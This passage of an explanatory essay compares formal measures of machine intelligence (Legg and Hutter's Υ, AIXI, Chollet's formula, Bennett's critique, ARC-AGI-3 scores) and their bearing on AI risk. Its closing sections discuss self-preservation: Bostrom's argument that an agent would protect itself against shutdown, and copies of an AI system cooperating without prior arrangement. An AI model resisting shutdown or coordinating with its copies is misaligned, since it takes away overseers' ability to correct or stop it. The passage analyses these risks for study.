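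In Vadinský's tests, some versions of MC-AIXI with more memory scored lower. By Legg and Hutter's standard, the extra memory made those versions less intelligent. Someone who counted memory as part of intelligence might instead say that a more intelligent program did worse. The second description at least gives researchers a reason to ask why. It also leaves the link between intelligence and power, on which many risk arguments depend, open to investigation.

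### Should intelligence include limits on resources?

Several definitions that Legg and Hutter collected require an agent to work within limits. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls intelligence the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as adapting to an environment "with insufficient knowledge and resources". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, include limits of speed and complexity in their definition.

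Legg and Hutter consider adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, every real agent has to cope with them, so the definition need not mention them. If the limits are avoidable, a new kind of computer might one day make machines vastly more powerful, and it would be odd to deny that those machines were intelligent because they had plenty of resources.

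Legg and Hutter criticise W. D. Smith's proposed test on similar grounds. Smith allows only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They accept this as a practical restriction but not as part of a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a breakthrough let agents solve some harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

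Υ's environments wait for each action, so real resource limits never affect an agent's score. This makes the claim that resource limits are superfluous less convincing. If the environments ran in real time, a slow agent would miss opportunities and its score would fall, without the definition having to mention resources.

Wang's definition conflicts with Υ more deeply. If intelligence is a way of coping with too little knowledge and computing power, AIXI doesn't need it in the usual sense, because its computation is unlimited. The agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's scale might therefore not belong on Wang's at all. Wang's own system, NARS, illustrates his definition by drawing uncertain conclusions from limited evidence in real time and revising them as new information arrives (Bennett, 2025, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*).

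One reason to treat efficiency as central comes from Newell and Simon, who, as Block reports, held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each additional step multiplies the work by, say, ten. This requirement would exclude Block's table, whose size explodes with the length of the conversation. Block replies that adding it concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the requirement is hard to state correctly. Requiring an agent to avoid the explosion altogether might exclude people, while requiring it only to postpone the explosion for long enough might admit a compact version of his machine.

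Ben Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, puts resources into the formula. He replaces Υ's weights with probabilities for environments and goals that someone has to choose. He then divides the agent's success at each goal by the computing resources it used. In simplified form, the score is

Σ w(μ, g) × V(π, μ, g) / Q(π, μ, g)

Here w is the weight of goal g in environment μ, V is how well agent π achieves the goal, and Q is the amount of computation the agent uses.

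Dividing an agent's value by the resources it uses can favour agents that do very little. Suppose one agent achieves a value of 0.9 with 1,000 units of computation, a second achieves 0.3 with 100 units, and a third acts at random and achieves 0.1 with one unit. Their scores are 0.0009, 0.003 and 0.1, so the random agent ranks first. This ratio may be a fair measure of efficiency, but few people would call it intelligence.

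Giving every agent the same fixed budget avoids this problem. A tester could compare the agents' results with 1,000 units of computation each, then repeat the comparison with 100 units and with a million. For assessing risk, this series would be more useful than a single score because the price of computation changes. A task that only a large company can afford to run today may be affordable for a small group a few years later.

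Legg and Hutter say that a key goal of AI is to find the most efficient algorithms, those that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. They also point out that Υ measures one kind of efficiency, how quickly an agent learns from its experience.

### Skill that designers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that a performance test can measure the wrong thing even when it covers many tasks. He objects that developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data, so the resulting score is weak evidence of how well the system would handle something new.

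Chess is his clearest example. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its developers may have worked out how to play, in which case the program is a product of their intelligence. Block makes much the same point about his programmers.

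Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He considers a stated range of tasks and asks how much a system achieved beyond what its built-in knowledge and experience already supplied. Leaving out some weights and averages, his formula gives each task a contribution of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the priors nor the training examples provide. Chollet measures all three in terms of program length, as fractions of the length of the shortest adequate solution.

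Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, and each gets 0.3 of the solution from experience. The first starts with 0.1 built in and works out the remaining 0.6, so its contribution is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3), or 1.5. The second starts with 0.6 built in and works out the remaining 0.1, so its contribution is 0.1/(0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.11. If a system has the whole solution built in, its contribution is zero, however well it performs.

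Chollet reads "achieving goals" in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as referring to skill, and "in a wide range of environments" as referring to generality. He takes the definition to imply that the agent must learn tasks it doesn't know in advance. He objects that adding up skill, even over many tasks, doesn't separate what the agent learned from what it was given. He also wants to measure a human-like form of intelligence over a limited range of tasks, whereas Υ covers every computable environment.

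The objection is partly right. Υ does penalise an agent that needs a lot of experience, because the agent loses reward while it is learning. But Υ doesn't penalise built-in knowledge. The table of AIXI's first moves learns nothing and still scores close to the top, while it would get no credit under Chollet's formula.

Whether that makes the table unintelligent depends again on how people use the word. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a paper written as a dialogue. One speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Ng treats intelligence and efficient learning as separate dimensions. He imagines a language model that answers correctly but can no longer learn, because nobody can change its settings. By his definition, the model is still intelligent at the tasks it can do.

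Chollet's formula has some of the same technical problems as Υ, because it also depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett calls Chollet's definition a descendant of Legg and Hutter's for this reason. Anyone applying Chollet's formula would also have to know how much relevant knowledge a system started with, which is very hard to establish for a model trained on much of the internet.

Both skill and the ability to learn matter for risk, but in different situations. The risk that someone will use a system to write malicious software depends on its present skill, however the developers obtained it. The risk that a system will get around safeguards it has never encountered depends more on its ability to learn from a few attempts.

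### How ARC-AGI stands now

Chollet's formula is hard to apply to real systems, so he designed a test meant to control for prior knowledge. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid changing into another, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are intended to require only basic knowledge that people have from early childhood.

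In ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the system plays small, unfamiliar games without instructions and must discover how they work and what counts as success. Having to act makes the test closer to Legg and Hutter's framework than the original puzzles were, although people designed the games and chose which ones to include.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published its results for Anthropic's model in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and for OpenAI's in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reported the result for Google's Gemini in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The starting score for ARC-AGI-3 comes from the foundation's paper on the test.

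| Test | System | Score | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | Verified by the foundation, at $0.52 a task |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | Verified by the foundation |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Best score at the March 2026 release, on unpublished games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | July 2026, on unpublished games |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | September 2026, with the foundation's Standard harness |
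| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | The same day, with its Provider Adapter harness |

A harness is the software around a model that passes it information and carries out its actions. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so the foundation uses it to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness includes OpenAI's features for managing what information stays available to the model during a long game. The difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent therefore comes from the setup and does not show that the model improved.

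People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, so even the lower figure shows that the best systems have come much closer to human performance in six months. The scores don't show how they did it. By Chollet's own argument, a developer could produce some of this skill by training a model on thousands of similar games. Keeping the test games unpublished prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on others like them. The foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is an artificial general intelligence.

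### An agent outside the world

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the agent and the environment only exchange actions, observations and rewards. Nothing in the environment can read the agent's code, slow it down, copy it or stop it. By contrast, a real AI system runs on chips that need electricity, and its operators can retrain it or switch it off.

Suppose an environment contains a red button that destroys the computer running the agent. The formula can represent this only as a button that ends all reward. In the formula, the environment keeps sending observations and the agent keeps choosing actions after the button is pressed, even though that computer no longer exists.

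The version of Υ in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* comes slightly closer, because its environments may stop responding. Leike and Hutter say this could represent the end of the environment or the death of the agent, and their results hold either way. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Cole Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) argues that the missing probability could equally represent complete ignorance about what comes next, and studies how an agent should value its prospects on each reading.

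Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring (2012) removed the boundary altogether in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In their earlier work on reward tampering, they had let the environment rewrite an agent's code. Here the environment also runs the code. Designers choose a program of limited length and place it in the world, and from then on the world determines how fast the program runs, what it does and how it changes. In simplified form, the best program is the one that gives the highest value of

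Σ ρ(h | p) × u(h), among programs p of at most l bits

Here h is a possible history of the world after the designers start program p, ρ is the probability of that history, and u is how good it is.

This measure accounts for limited resources without a separate rule. A program that takes a year to choose its first action will usually achieve little, because the world changes in the meantime. A program that lets someone destroy its computer loses whatever it could have achieved afterwards. But someone has to supply a probability for every history of the world and a judgment of how good each one is, so the score is no longer universal. It measures how useful a program would be in a particular world, according to a particular set of values.

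In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (2015), Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described two problems that a more general theory would have to solve. The first is induction, in which an agent must use its observations to work out what kind of universe contains it and runs its computations. The second is interaction, in which the agent must learn to achieve complicated goals in such a universe. Solomonoff and Hutter had formalised both problems for agents outside their environments, but Soares found that their methods don't transfer easily to agents that are part of theirs.

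One reason is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world, so it can't contain a complete model of it. AIXI can consider every computable environment in full detail because it has unlimited computing power. An agent inside the world also has to recognise which part of its model is itself, but an agent separate from its environment never has to do this.

### The interpreter between software and world

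Bennett has a different objection to the boundary. An AI program can do nothing until hardware turns its outputs into behaviour, and the behaviour succeeds or fails only in a particular environment. If f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware that interprets it and f₃ the environment that decides whether it succeeds, the result is

f₃(f₂(f₁))

Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result even when the software, f₁, stays the same. Bennett therefore considers claims about success based on software alone pointless. He calls the view that such claims can be made "computational dualism", after Descartes's belief that the pineal gland connects the mind to the body.

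For example, a program that always sends "up" earns nothing in the alternation game. If it runs on a robot whose wiring reverses every second command, the robot goes up, down, up, down and earns the full reward. The program's partial score across the two earlier games rises from 2/1024 to 8/1024, although the program is the same.

Legg and Hutter could reply that the agent doesn't have to be software. Their framework allows anything that chooses actions, so a tester could count the whole robot, including its wiring, as the agent. This works if everyone agrees where the robot ends and the environment begins. The two ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra show that where testers draw this boundary can matter a great deal, since neither is a result for the model alone.

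Bennett proposes describing the software, hardware and environment together. A task then includes a body, its surroundings and a goal, and one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some more. He argues that this covers efficiency in using both data and energy. However, it doesn't rank two systems if each can do something the other can't, as is the case with most real systems. Weighting the tasks would rank them, but would bring back the problem of choosing the weights.

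### Recent work on embedded agents

Some researchers have recently tried to move AIXI inside its environment instead of replacing it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state exactly how critics say AIXI would fail as a model of an embedded agent, and to prove that these failures occur. They focus on a version of AIXI that uses the universal prior to predict its own actions as well as its observations.

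Predicting its own actions lets an agent treat itself as one more part of the world, but makes decisions harder. To choose between two actions, the agent must consider what would follow from each, even if it confidently predicts that it won't take one of them. If it has never acted that way, it may have learned very little from experience about the consequences.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues (2025) also study agents that predict their own actions, particularly when several of them interact. An agent that is uncertain about its own future choices can use them as evidence about another agent running a similar algorithm. The researchers show that such agents can cooperate in ways that agents in the standard theory can't. These results concern ideal agents, but they bear on a practical question about risk, whether copies of an AI system might act together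 without arranging it beforehand.

This work matters most for arguments about shutdown. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any goal would protect itself, but this applies to a machine only if the machine recognises that it runs on a particular computer and that losing that computer would end its influence. Υ doesn't test for this directly. A high-scoring agent might learn to protect its hardware because it expects reward to stop otherwise, or it might carelessly damage the hardware because nothing in its experience has shown what would happen.
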